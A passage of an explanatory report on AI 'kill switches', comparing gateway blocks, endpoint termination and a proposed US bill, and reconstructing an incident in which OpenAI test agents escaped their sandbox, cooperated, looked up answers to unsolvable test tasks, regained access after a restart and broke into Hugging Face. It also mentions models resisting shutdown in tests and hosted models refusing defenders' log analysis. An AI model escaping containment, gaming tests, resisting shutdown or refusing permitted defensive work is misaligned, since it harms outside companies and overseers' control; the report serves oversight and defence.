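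Rehearsals are less disruptive. Wallis (2026) observes in *Mandatory kill switch for AI* that people trust an off switch only once they have seen it work. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". The clerk's company could block one department's model on a quiet day, and might find that some agents switch to another model by themselves or that nobody remembers how to match an invoice to an order. It should also practice the restart, which was the slow part in 2024.

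McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organizations to plan for losing their AI, since a shutdown could disrupt work around the world. The simplest plan is to have a second model from another provider. The June order named only two models, so Anthropic's customers could in principle have switched to an older model or a competitor's, though Legion's lawsuit suggests that switching was not easy for everyone. For military systems, the Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the government should have the authority to return to an earlier version and keep essential operations going if its relationship with the vendor fails.

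A backup model is meant to make a shutdown less disruptive, but it can also defeat the kill switch. If a clerk uses an agent to pay invoices and the agent moves to a second model automatically, blocking the first model does not stop it. The company should let a person decide when to start the backup. Until then, the clerk can pay the urgent invoices herself.

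## Which AI systems each kind of switch can reach

A company can generally stop agents on devices that run its security software and refuse AI requests that pass through its gateways. It can't stop an agent that runs on someone else's machine and sends its requests by another route. A company that blocks one model also has to know whether its switch covers the backup model. An order under H.R. 9917 could stop a model at the large company that hosts it, but not a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

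The table assumes that every product feature works as described, including the endpoint termination that CrowdStrike promised but hadn't released at launch. It also assumes that Congress has passed H.R. 9917 as introduced and that a covered incident has occurred, since the Secretary of Homeland Security couldn't issue an order without one.

| AI system | Gateway block | Endpoint termination | Government order |
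|---|---|---|---|
| Approved agent on a managed laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the bill covers its model |
| Agent whose model requests skip the gateway | No | Yes, if the sensor recognizes it | Yes, if the bill covers its model |
| Agent hosted by an outside software supplier | Rarely | No | Yes, if the bill covers its model |
| Agent on an employee's personal device | Only if it uses the company's gateway | No | Yes, if the bill covers its model |
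| Open-weight model on the company's own server | Yes, if requests pass through a gateway | Yes, if the server has a sensor | Probably not |
| Attacker's agent, run from elsewhere | No | No | Only if it uses a covered, hosted model |
| Frontier model inside its developer's own systems | Only if the developer has a gateway there | Only if the developer has sensors there | Doubtful if the model is unreleased |

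Even where the table has a "yes" in both the first and last columns, a gateway block leaves the model running for every other company's customers and staff, while a government order could take it away from all of them.

### Agents on managed laptops

A company can easily stop an approved agent on a managed laptop because it controls both the device and the agent's connection to the model. It still has to check which operating systems and agents the kill switch product supports.

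Guardian's support for Linux is uncertain. CrowdStrike's September press release and NAND Research leave Linux out, and the company's blog post includes only "supported" Linux endpoints. A company that runs agents on Linux should therefore test Guardian on its own version before relying on it. None of the three descriptions mentions phones. CrowdStrike (2026) lists a new app for iPhones and Android phones among its November releases, but the app is for reading reports about attackers and has no stated role in controlling agents.

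Guardian can inspect and block individual steps in five coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor. CrowdStrike says the rule that decides which agents may run at all applies to "supported AI agent types". If one of the clerk's colleagues wrote his own small agent in Python, a common programming language, it would be on no vendor's list and would look much like any other Python program on the laptop. The sensor could stop it once someone had identified it. CrowdStrike also promises to discover "previously unknown" agents, so Guardian might find this one. A company could easily test that claim by writing such an agent and checking whether it appears in the inventory.

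### Requests that skip the gateway

The colleague could also pay for his own account with a model provider and put the account's access key into his agent. The agent would then send its requests straight to the provider, bypassing the gateway.

On a managed laptop, the sensor can make up for this. CrowdStrike's *Watch the Fal.Con Europe keynotes* page says that Guardian combines controls inside agents with "endpoint network inspection", which should reveal a program that contacts a model provider directly. The security team could then stop the program or block the provider's address on the company's network. A company can also prevent much of the problem by storing its provider keys only in the gateway, so that its agents have no key for direct contact, although an employee could still use a key he bought himself.

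Some requests pass through a gateway that the kill switch can't control. CrowdStrike's June announcement named eight gateway partners. If the clerk's company had built its own gateway instead of using a partner's, its engineers would probably have to connect it to the kill switch themselves or set up a separate block there.

CrowdStrike quotes Raj Rajamani, JetStream's chief executive, as saying in the same announcement that "you can't secure AI with gateways alone". He is right, because a gateway is sure to reach only one of the seven systems in the table, the approved agent on the managed laptop. He does have a commercial reason to say so, since he sells a product that also works on devices.

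### Agents on machines the company doesn't manage

Many companies use agents they didn't install. The clerk's company might subscribe to an online accounting service that adds an agent for matching invoices to orders. That agent runs on the supplier's servers and uses the supplier's account with a model provider. The clerk's company has no sensor on those servers, and the agent's requests would pass through the company's gateway only if the supplier agreed to route them there.

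The company can still turn the agent off if the supplier provides a setting for it. CrowdStrike sells tools that look for risky agents inside suppliers' services, including custom versions of ChatGPT that can take sensitive actions. It says the tools can automatically block risky access or disable a compromised agent. This presumably works only if the supplier's service accepts such commands, and a small accounting service may not.

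A company has more control over an agent that it builds itself and runs on rented machines. In November, CrowdStrike announced connections to two Amazon cloud services where customers run their own agents and applications. Amazon owns the machines, but the customer decides what runs on them, so this case is closer to the managed laptop than to the accounting service.

A government order to the model's provider, by contrast, works regardless of whose server the agent runs on. If the provider stops the model, the accounting service's agent stops too. The bill might also reach the accounting service directly. Its definition of a covered entity includes a company that "operates a system that incorporates" covered technology, although only a very large software supplier would have the required $500 million in revenue from it.

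On personal devices, the gateway can reach some agents that endpoint termination can't. Endpoint termination can't work on a home laptop without the sensor, and an employee may reasonably refuse to let her employer install one. But CrowdStrike says its gateway can enforce policy on "managed and unmanaged devices". If the clerk works from home and reaches the company's AI account through the gateway, the security team can cut her agent off. If she uploads the same invoices to a chatbot she pays for herself, neither control applies.

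### What revoking credentials adds

The company controls access to its own data, so it can limit what an agent does even when it can't stop the agent. For example, it could disconnect the accounting service from the company's email. The supplier's agent would keep running and keep any invoices it had already copied, but it would receive no new ones. Cutting off access also works against an agent on the clerk's home laptop, and against an attacker's agent that has stolen an employee's login.

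In June, CrowdStrike (2026) announced Continuous Identity for AI Agents, a service meant to control agents' access more precisely. Many programs log in with an API key, a fixed password that works for anyone who copies it until somebody cancels it. The service replaces these keys with a separate identity for each agent, based on an open standard called SPIFFE. When an agent requests access, the service checks who owns the agent, who is calling it and how secure the caller's device is. It works in online services, in cloud systems and on a company's own premises.

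It also covers agents that hand work to other agents. If the clerk's agent calls a second agent to check a supplier's tax number, the service keeps the information about the clerk and her agent attached to that request, so the company can cut off both agents together. With ordinary keys, the security team might revoke the first agent's login and overlook the second agent's.

CrowdStrike has since connected its identity service to its gateway, so the gateway can also control which company systems each agent may use. Instead of blocking the model, a security team could, for example, let the clerk's agent keep reading invoices but deny it access to the payment system.

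AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's product chief, conceded in September that the identity system isn't foolproof. According to SiliconANGLE, the service never gives an agent more privileges than the person who started it. That would keep the clerk's agent from reading personnel files, but the agent could still schedule the bad payments because the clerk is allowed to schedule payments. If an outside organization controls the login, as the bank does here, the company has to ask that organization to revoke the login.

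### A frontier model inside its developer's own systems

OpenAI's customers had no part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, so no switch they owned could have helped. OpenAI and Hugging Face could each have stopped a different part of it.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents and the model behind them. A developer can buy the same security products as other companies, but it would have to install a sensor inside each test environment, and its research agents may send their requests straight to its own model servers instead of through a gateway. CrowdStrike is moving toward protecting such machines, and in November it announced a partnership with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, to protect the work customers run there.

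Hugging Face could have stopped any intruding program on its own servers and revoked any login the agents had stolen. That would have ended the break-in, but OpenAI's model would still have been running and could have tried to break into another company.

A sensor is also least dependable against an agent that is good at hacking. In remarks that Slashdot reproduces from CSO Online, Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that a kill switch's effectiveness depends partly on which environments it covers and on whether the agent or the security system has been compromised. She was talking about companies in general, but her remarks apply more strongly to a developer, whose models may be better at hacking than anything its customers run.

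H.R. 9917 may also fail to cover models that a company has not released. Its exception for structured testing might exclude an incident that begins during a test. To be a covered entity, a company must also make "such technology" available to a third party and earn revenue from it, and a developer does neither with an unreleased model. If a court read the definition strictly, the Secretary could order OpenAI to stop a model that it sells but not a newer one that it has not released.

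This gap is awkward for the bill's main sponsor, Ted Lieu, who told CNBC in August that Congress had to pass the bill this year because "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights private, were already hacking other companies without authorization. The CNBC story, which Lieu's office posted, gives the Hugging Face incident as background (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). CISA, the cybersecurity agency that would write the bill's rules, might be able to close the gap, because it has to consider a system's capabilities and deployment when it updates the definitions. But a court might not let it cover an unreleased model, because the bill refers to models that a company offers to others.

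### Copies outside the developer's control

Both switches depend on someone who runs the agent or the model and will obey. With an open-weight model, that may be a person nobody can identify. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and made its weights public on November 4. On December 3 it led all open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

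Moonshot and the cloud companies that offer Kimi can each stop the copies on their own servers, and so can the clerk's company if it has downloaded the model. The company's gateway can refuse requests to a model on its own servers as easily as requests to one in another country. CrowdStrike is also selling to companies that have such equipment, and customers who buy Dell's AI hardware with Nvidia chips can choose its software to protect what they run. The uncertainty about which systems Guardian supports matters most for these servers, because they probably run Linux.

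None of these companies can stop a copy on a criminal's server. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that some attackers used cheap open models and others bought access to hosted models from illicit resellers.

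A provider can close a reseller's accounts, though the reseller may open more. The Secretary could order such suspensions under H.R. 9917, but they would not affect the attackers who used open models. The suspensions might also push some of the resellers' customers toward those models.

The center said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A company can't shut down an agent on an attacker's machine, but the company's sensor can block a malicious program that the agent sends to a company laptop. Blocking such programs is ordinary security work that companies needed before there were AI agents.

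Developers can also make a model less dangerous before they publish it. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Unlike a filter on a hosted service, this precaution still applies when people download the weights and run the model themselves. But it is a modest precaution. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal and 33% for its predecessor, and anyone with the weights could train them further on the missing material.

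Open-weight models also limit how long a shutdown of a hosted model can help, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by only some months. If the Secretary suspended a closed model because it was too good at finding flaws in software, an open model might reach the same level before the end of the next year. The order could still be worth issuing, since defenders could use those months to repair their systems, but it would delay the danger rather than remove it.

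### What the bill requires for released weights and foreign developers

Lieu has said that H.R. 9917 wouldn't affect open-weight models, but the bill's text is less clear and never mentions them by name. A developer that only published weights would probably fall outside the bill, which covers only developers that offer a model "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Downloading a whole model and running it independently is not very similar to using a hosted service. A developer that only published weights might also earn little revenue from the model.

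But many developers, such as Moonshot, both publish a model's weights and sell a hosted version. If the hosted version brought in enough money, H.R. 9917 would cover the developer and require it to be able to "stop inference" of its model. That requirement isn't limited to machines the developer controls, unlike the shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047. Read literally, the bill would require something no developer can do after publishing a model, so a covered company could comply only by keeping its weights private. The sponsors almost certainly don't want that, and CISA could rule it out in one line.

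The definition also applies to any company that operates a covered system, even one it didn't build, although the sponsors use the phrase "covered developer." An American cloud company that hosted Kimi for its customers could therefore receive an order even though Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is in China. This may be the bill's most useful power over foreign open-weight models, but it would reach only hosts with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology. Customers who lost the model there could move to a smaller host or download it.

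Some open-weight models may have taken too little computing power to meet the bill's $100 million threshold. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024, it estimated that the official training cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, which the bill might include because it counts the computing used to develop a system. But those would have had to cost 17 times as much as the training for V3 to reach the threshold. Newer models have probably cost more, and Moonshot's costs for K3.1 Pro may be above or below the threshold.

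The definitions are not limited to American companies, so a foreign developer that sold a large enough service would have the same duties as OpenAI. Those duties would be harder to enforce, though. The Secretary could investigate abroad only "consistent with applicable law", and China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without Beijing's approval. That could prevent CISA from checking whether a Chinese developer had obeyed an order. A daily penalty of $20 million would also matter much less to a developer without American offices or customers whose payments a court could seize than to one that had them.

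The bill also gives the Secretary no power to block a foreign company's website or forbid Americans to use its model. Congress may have good reasons to omit those powers, which would resemble internet censorship, but without them the bill relies on the foreign developer's cooperation.

### Acting on data centers or chips

If a model's developer can't or won't stop it, a government could instead act on the machines that run it, as Alex Sobel's amendment would in British data centers. This would miss a copy on a single server somewhere else. Training a frontier model takes a large data center, but running one copy takes much less. Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion weights. Engineers can store each one in half a byte with some loss of quality, for a total of about 500 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has more than 1,100 gigabytes of memory on those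 chips. It costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so few people would have one at home, but a criminal group could rent one or hide one in an office. The server uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, so nobody would find it by looking for unusual electricity use.

Closing large data centers would still limit how many copies ran at once, since a site with 100 megawatts for its computers could power about 10,000 such servers. That would hinder an attack on thousands of companies at the same time, but an attack on one hospital might need only the server in the office. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* found that American officials have no quick and lawful way to cut power even to the large sites, and its proposals could not extend to data centers under another government.

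Controls built into a chip could follow it wherever its owner took it. Under Mark Nitzberg's idea, a chip would stop unless it regularly received a message from the authorities, but this would stop harmless programs along with dangerous ones. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more selective control that pairs each AI chip with a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to monitor how the chip is used. The second processor could enforce rules such as a limit on the computing power used for training or a requirement that certain models run only under certain conditions.

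They call the design technically challenging. The chip's owner has it in his own building and can take as long as he likes to open the enclosure. If a government wanted to use the design against a stolen or downloaded model, the processor would also have to recognize that model after someone had altered it. Chips that companies have already bought don't have the processor, and data centers use chips for years, so plenty of unprotected chips would remain in use even if a law required the processor tomorrow. Buyers could also look for chips from a country that didn't require it, and Huawei already makes AI chips in China.

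Chip controls need agreement among governments. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes what countries would need in place before they could halt dangerous AI work together. One early requirement is knowing where the chips are, which is hard for chips already sold. An international agreement could close many of the gaps in a national law, but governments would have to negotiate it before an emergency, and the countries that stayed out would be the obvious places to run a banned model.

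Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a global cutoff almost impossible, examined the options for stopping a rogue AI that had already spread across the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three: shutting down the internet worldwide, disabling electronics with the pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, and releasing another AI to hunt the first. He found none of them dependable. The first two would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to coordinate the response, and the third would put a second AI beyond anyone's control.

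## Whether a shutdown can come in time

An agent within reach of a switch keeps working until the stop takes effect. First somebody or something has to detect the problem. Then a person usually has to decide what to do, and the block itself takes time to enforce. A simple formula gives the cost of waiting:

actions completed before the stop = actions per minute × total delay in minutes

### Detection, decision and enforcement

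Suppose an agent completes 30 actions a minute, and its company needs 4 minutes to detect a problem, 5 to decide and 1 to enforce the stop. The total delay is 10 minutes, so the agent completes 300 actions in that time. These numbers and those in the table are invented. The table shows how the total changes when one part of the delay changes.

| Change | Detect | Decide | Enforce | Actions before the stop |
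|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 min | 5 min | 1 min | 300 |
| Enforcement becomes instant | 4 min | 5 min | 0 min | 270 |
| Better monitoring | 1 min | 5 min | 1 min | 210 |
| The stop is automatic | 4 min | 0 min | 1 min | 150 |
| A second approver takes 10 more minutes | 4 min | 15 min | 1 min | 600 |
| Government departments consult for two more hours | 4 min | 125 min | 1 min | 3,900 |

Vendors mostly advertise fast enforcement. JetStream promises to halt an agent in seconds, and CrowdStrike promises on its product page to "rapidly cut off access" to chosen models. In the example, going from one minute to a few seconds prevents fewer than 30 actions. A company with no switch would gain much more. If its team needed an hour to reach the provider and get the agent's account blocked, the agent would complete 2,070 actions in that time.

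CrowdStrike's switch doesn't shorten the other two parts of the delay, which are detection and the decision to shut down. Falcon Guardian's monitoring may speed up detection, but the decision takes as long as the administrator needs.

A government order could make a shutdown faster to carry out when a faulty model is running at thousands of companies, because one provider can act for all of them. But deciding takes longer, because under H.R. 9917 the Secretary of Homeland Security must first learn of the incident and consult two other officials. In the earlier hypothetical case, the order came on day 11, by which time an agent completing 30 actions a minute around the clock would have completed 475,200. The provider and its customers could stop the agent themselves long before that, so the order matters most when they refuse to.

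The formula also understates the problem when many agents run at once. A thousand agents at the example's rate would complete 300,000 actions in 10 minutes. But the formula counts every action equally, and most may be harmless. If an agent copies a customer database in its first minute, stopping it in minute 3 instead of minute 10 may make little difference.

### Actions that a stop can't undo

Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik told CSO Online in November that a kill switch is "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". In her remarks, which Slashdot reproduces, she said that stopping an agent may prevent further actions but might not reverse those it has already taken, such as reading data, changing systems, sending messages or beginning transactions.

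Some harms an agent causes before it is shut down are easier to repair than others. The clerk's agent scheduled its payments on a Friday and the bank sends them on Monday, so her company has a weekend to cancel the three that would go to the thief. If the agent had instead emailed the thief a list of suppliers and their bank details, the company could not take that information back.

A company can therefore gain time by delaying its agents' actions. It could hold outgoing emails for 15 minutes, or keep deleted files for a month. With a 15-minute hold, a shutdown after the 10-minute delay in the example would still catch every email, provided that somebody also emptied the queue. Such a hold does little harm to supplier invoices, but it would work badly for an agent that answers customers in a live chat.

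Kaushik said a switch depends on detecting abnormal behavior quickly and on security software that nobody has compromised. An intruder who controls that software could hide the alert, block the shutdown, or both. Some models have also resisted shutdown in researchers' tests, which is a reason to put the switch where the agent can't reach it.

Other analysts quoted by CSO Online called CrowdStrike's switch promising on the details available, but said that only extensive use in live systems would show how well it works. Neither CrowdStrike nor any customer seems to have published a test of the switch or an account of using it in an emergency, though it had been on sale for only about a month by early December. A customer could run a basic test in an afternoon by setting a harmless agent to write a line to a file every two seconds, triggering the switch and counting the lines that appear afterward.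 Measuring detection is harder because the security team must not know when the test will start.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The best evidence on real delays comes from the July incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see whether two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the other was a research model for internal use only. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

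Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. In its later technical report, OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. The agents looked for the answers instead, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. The table gives the main dates, mostly from that report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and some forbidden internet access |
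| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
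| July 19 | OpenAI receives a new alert about activity in its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| July 23 | OpenAI staff report that the research model and its relatives are shut down |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more version of the model and shuts it down |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face uses AI to separate important security signals from routine ones, and a combination of signals revealed the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday, July 16, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The agents were active in its systems from July 11 to July 13, so they had access for less than three days. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's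 servers.

OpenAI took longer. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later was about agents' activity inside OpenAI that was unrelated to the break-in. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only after its investigators found stolen Hugging Face logins among the agents' files. If the agents' activity inside OpenAI had not set off the alert that weekend, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the attack back to it.

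The damage was serious but limited. Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. OpenAI added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also used exposed logins to enter four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

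In under 13 hours, the agents went from running a first program on one part of Hugging Face's production system to having administrator-level control in several parts. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks. It also says that Hugging Face's investigators rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 logged events. If those events were spread evenly over three days, they came at about four a minute, far below the 30 in the invented example. The agents got as far as they did because nobody stopped them for days. Even a security team that needed an hour to stop them, instead of 10 minutes, could have prevented most of the damage.

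During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with two hosted Anthropic models, Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai on its own machines. A government order to shut down a hosted model with strong hacking skills could likewise leave defenders without its help in the middle of an attack, so they would do well to have a model ready that they can run themselves.

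### Where either switch could have helped

CrowdStrike's switch did not exist in July. If OpenAI had already owned one and had sent its research agents' requests through a gateway, it could have cut the agents off within minutes on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. But the on-call staff had looked into the alert, traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they lacked the means to stop it. An alert about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, and a faster switch would not have changed that. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

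On July 5 OpenAI took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and then closed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found another way out. The leaders of the response had not yet understood that the agents were cooperating. With a kill switch, they would still have had to decide when to restart, with the same incomplete understanding of what had happened.

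The switch could have saved more time after July 20. Responders ended some of the agents' programs within hours, but the last known version of the research model kept running for nine more days. With a good inventory of what was running, connected to a way to stop it, they might have found that version sooner. OpenAI is now building a similar tool to halt tests across the company by type of agent, workload or task.

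A gateway block at Hugging Face would not have stopped the agents, because they ran on OpenAI's machines, but endpoint termination could have ended the programs they started on Hugging Face's own servers. SiliconANGLE quotes Shipley using the incident to promote Guardian, but he was talking about agents that a customer runs, and Hugging Face did not run the agents in this incident.

H.R. 9917 would probably have been too slow. It gives developers 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. If OpenAI had counted from the alert on June 27, its report would have been due on July 12, a day after the break-in began. If it had counted from July 20, the report would have been due on August 4, after the last known version of the model was off. The incident also may not have counted at all, because the bill has an exception for testing and focuses on models that companies offer to others.

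An order would also have been based on incomplete facts. On July 21 OpenAI called the more capable of the two models "pre-release", but a week later it said it had never meant to release that model. Fortune (2026) wrote on July 29 that details were still coming out piecemeal. To stop the right model in the first few days, a Secretary would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of which model that was.

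The bill could have been more useful for verifying the shutdown than for ordering it. OpenAI was already shutting the research model down by July 20, so an order would have added little. But CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would have had to verify that OpenAI had complied. An inspector who asked for a list of every running copy might have found the remaining version before July 29. That benefit is modest, but it would be larger with a developer less willing to look for remaining copies.

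### Anthropic's incidents and the European Commission

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Citing Bloomberg, Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

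An investigation that opens in December is too late to stop a break-in in July, but it could shorten the next delay if it led the companies to monitor their tests better or tell regulators sooner. That is uncertain because, according to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, including tests like these. The exemption makes sense when a model stays in the laboratory, but it is much harder to defend once the model has broken into another company.

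An agent can sometimes get out without hacking skills. EconoTimes reports that Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, told Bloomberg that a configuration error had given AI models internet access during evaluations. Lahav said Irregular fixed the error the same day. That is quick for a company, but it would have given the agents in the Hugging Face incident enough time to gain administrator-level control.

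### Automatic stops and human approval

Removing the human decision prevents half of the actions in the invented example, and many more at three in the morning, when the administrator may take an hour to wake up and log in. But software raises many false alarms, and each can halt useful work. If a suspicious line of text in an invoice were enough to trigger an automatic stop, an attacker could also plant one to shut down every agent in a company.

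CrowdStrike has left the decision to shut down an agent to people. Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, quotes Daniel Bernard, the company's chief business officer, as calling the choice "very binary", meaning that a customer either kills the agent or doesn't. Because there is no option in between, it is sensible to wait for a person's judgment.

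Automating a milder measure carries much less risk. Suppose that monitoring software throttles the agent in the example to one action a minute as soon as it detects a problem, and that the throttle takes a minute to work. The agent completes 150 actions in the first 5 minutes and 5 more while the administrator finishes deciding and the full stop takes effect. The total is 155 instead of 300, which is almost as good as with an automatic stop. If the alarm is false, the company has lost a few minutes of one agent's work.

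OpenAI combines automation with human judgment in another way. Its monitoring software reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they pause the activity. Together the two steps can take an hour, in which an agent working at 30 actions a minute would complete 1,800.

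That might have been enough in July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI was assessing its own monitoring after it had failed, and already knew what to look for. The estimate also covers only detection, which worked on June 27. The more important change is that staff who are unsure must now pause the test, whereas in June they could let it run. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

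Even an automatic stop may come too late for actions that nobody can undo, so checking them beforehand is safer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional mode in which a second model reviews any step that needs special permissions and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. When OpenAI tested this reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. These were preliminary experiments on past events, and an agent that knew about the reviewer might behave differently. Reviewing every step would also be slow. An agent that completes 30 actions a minute spends two seconds on each, so adding a two-second review would halve its speed. The clerk's company could review only payments to new bank details and let the agent open invoices without review.

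An automatic government order is still unattractive, because one false alarm could take a model away from every customer. The provider is better placed to act first, by throttling the model or suspending one of its abilities while officials consult. H.R. 9917 does not require this. Adding that duty would probably save more time than shortening the consultation, since the provider will usually know about the problem days before the Secretary does.

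Restarting calls for more caution than stopping, because there is rarely a reason to hurry. OpenAI ended a two-day pause in early July before its staff understood what the agents had been doing. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI now approves restarts one workload at a time, with restrictions on each.
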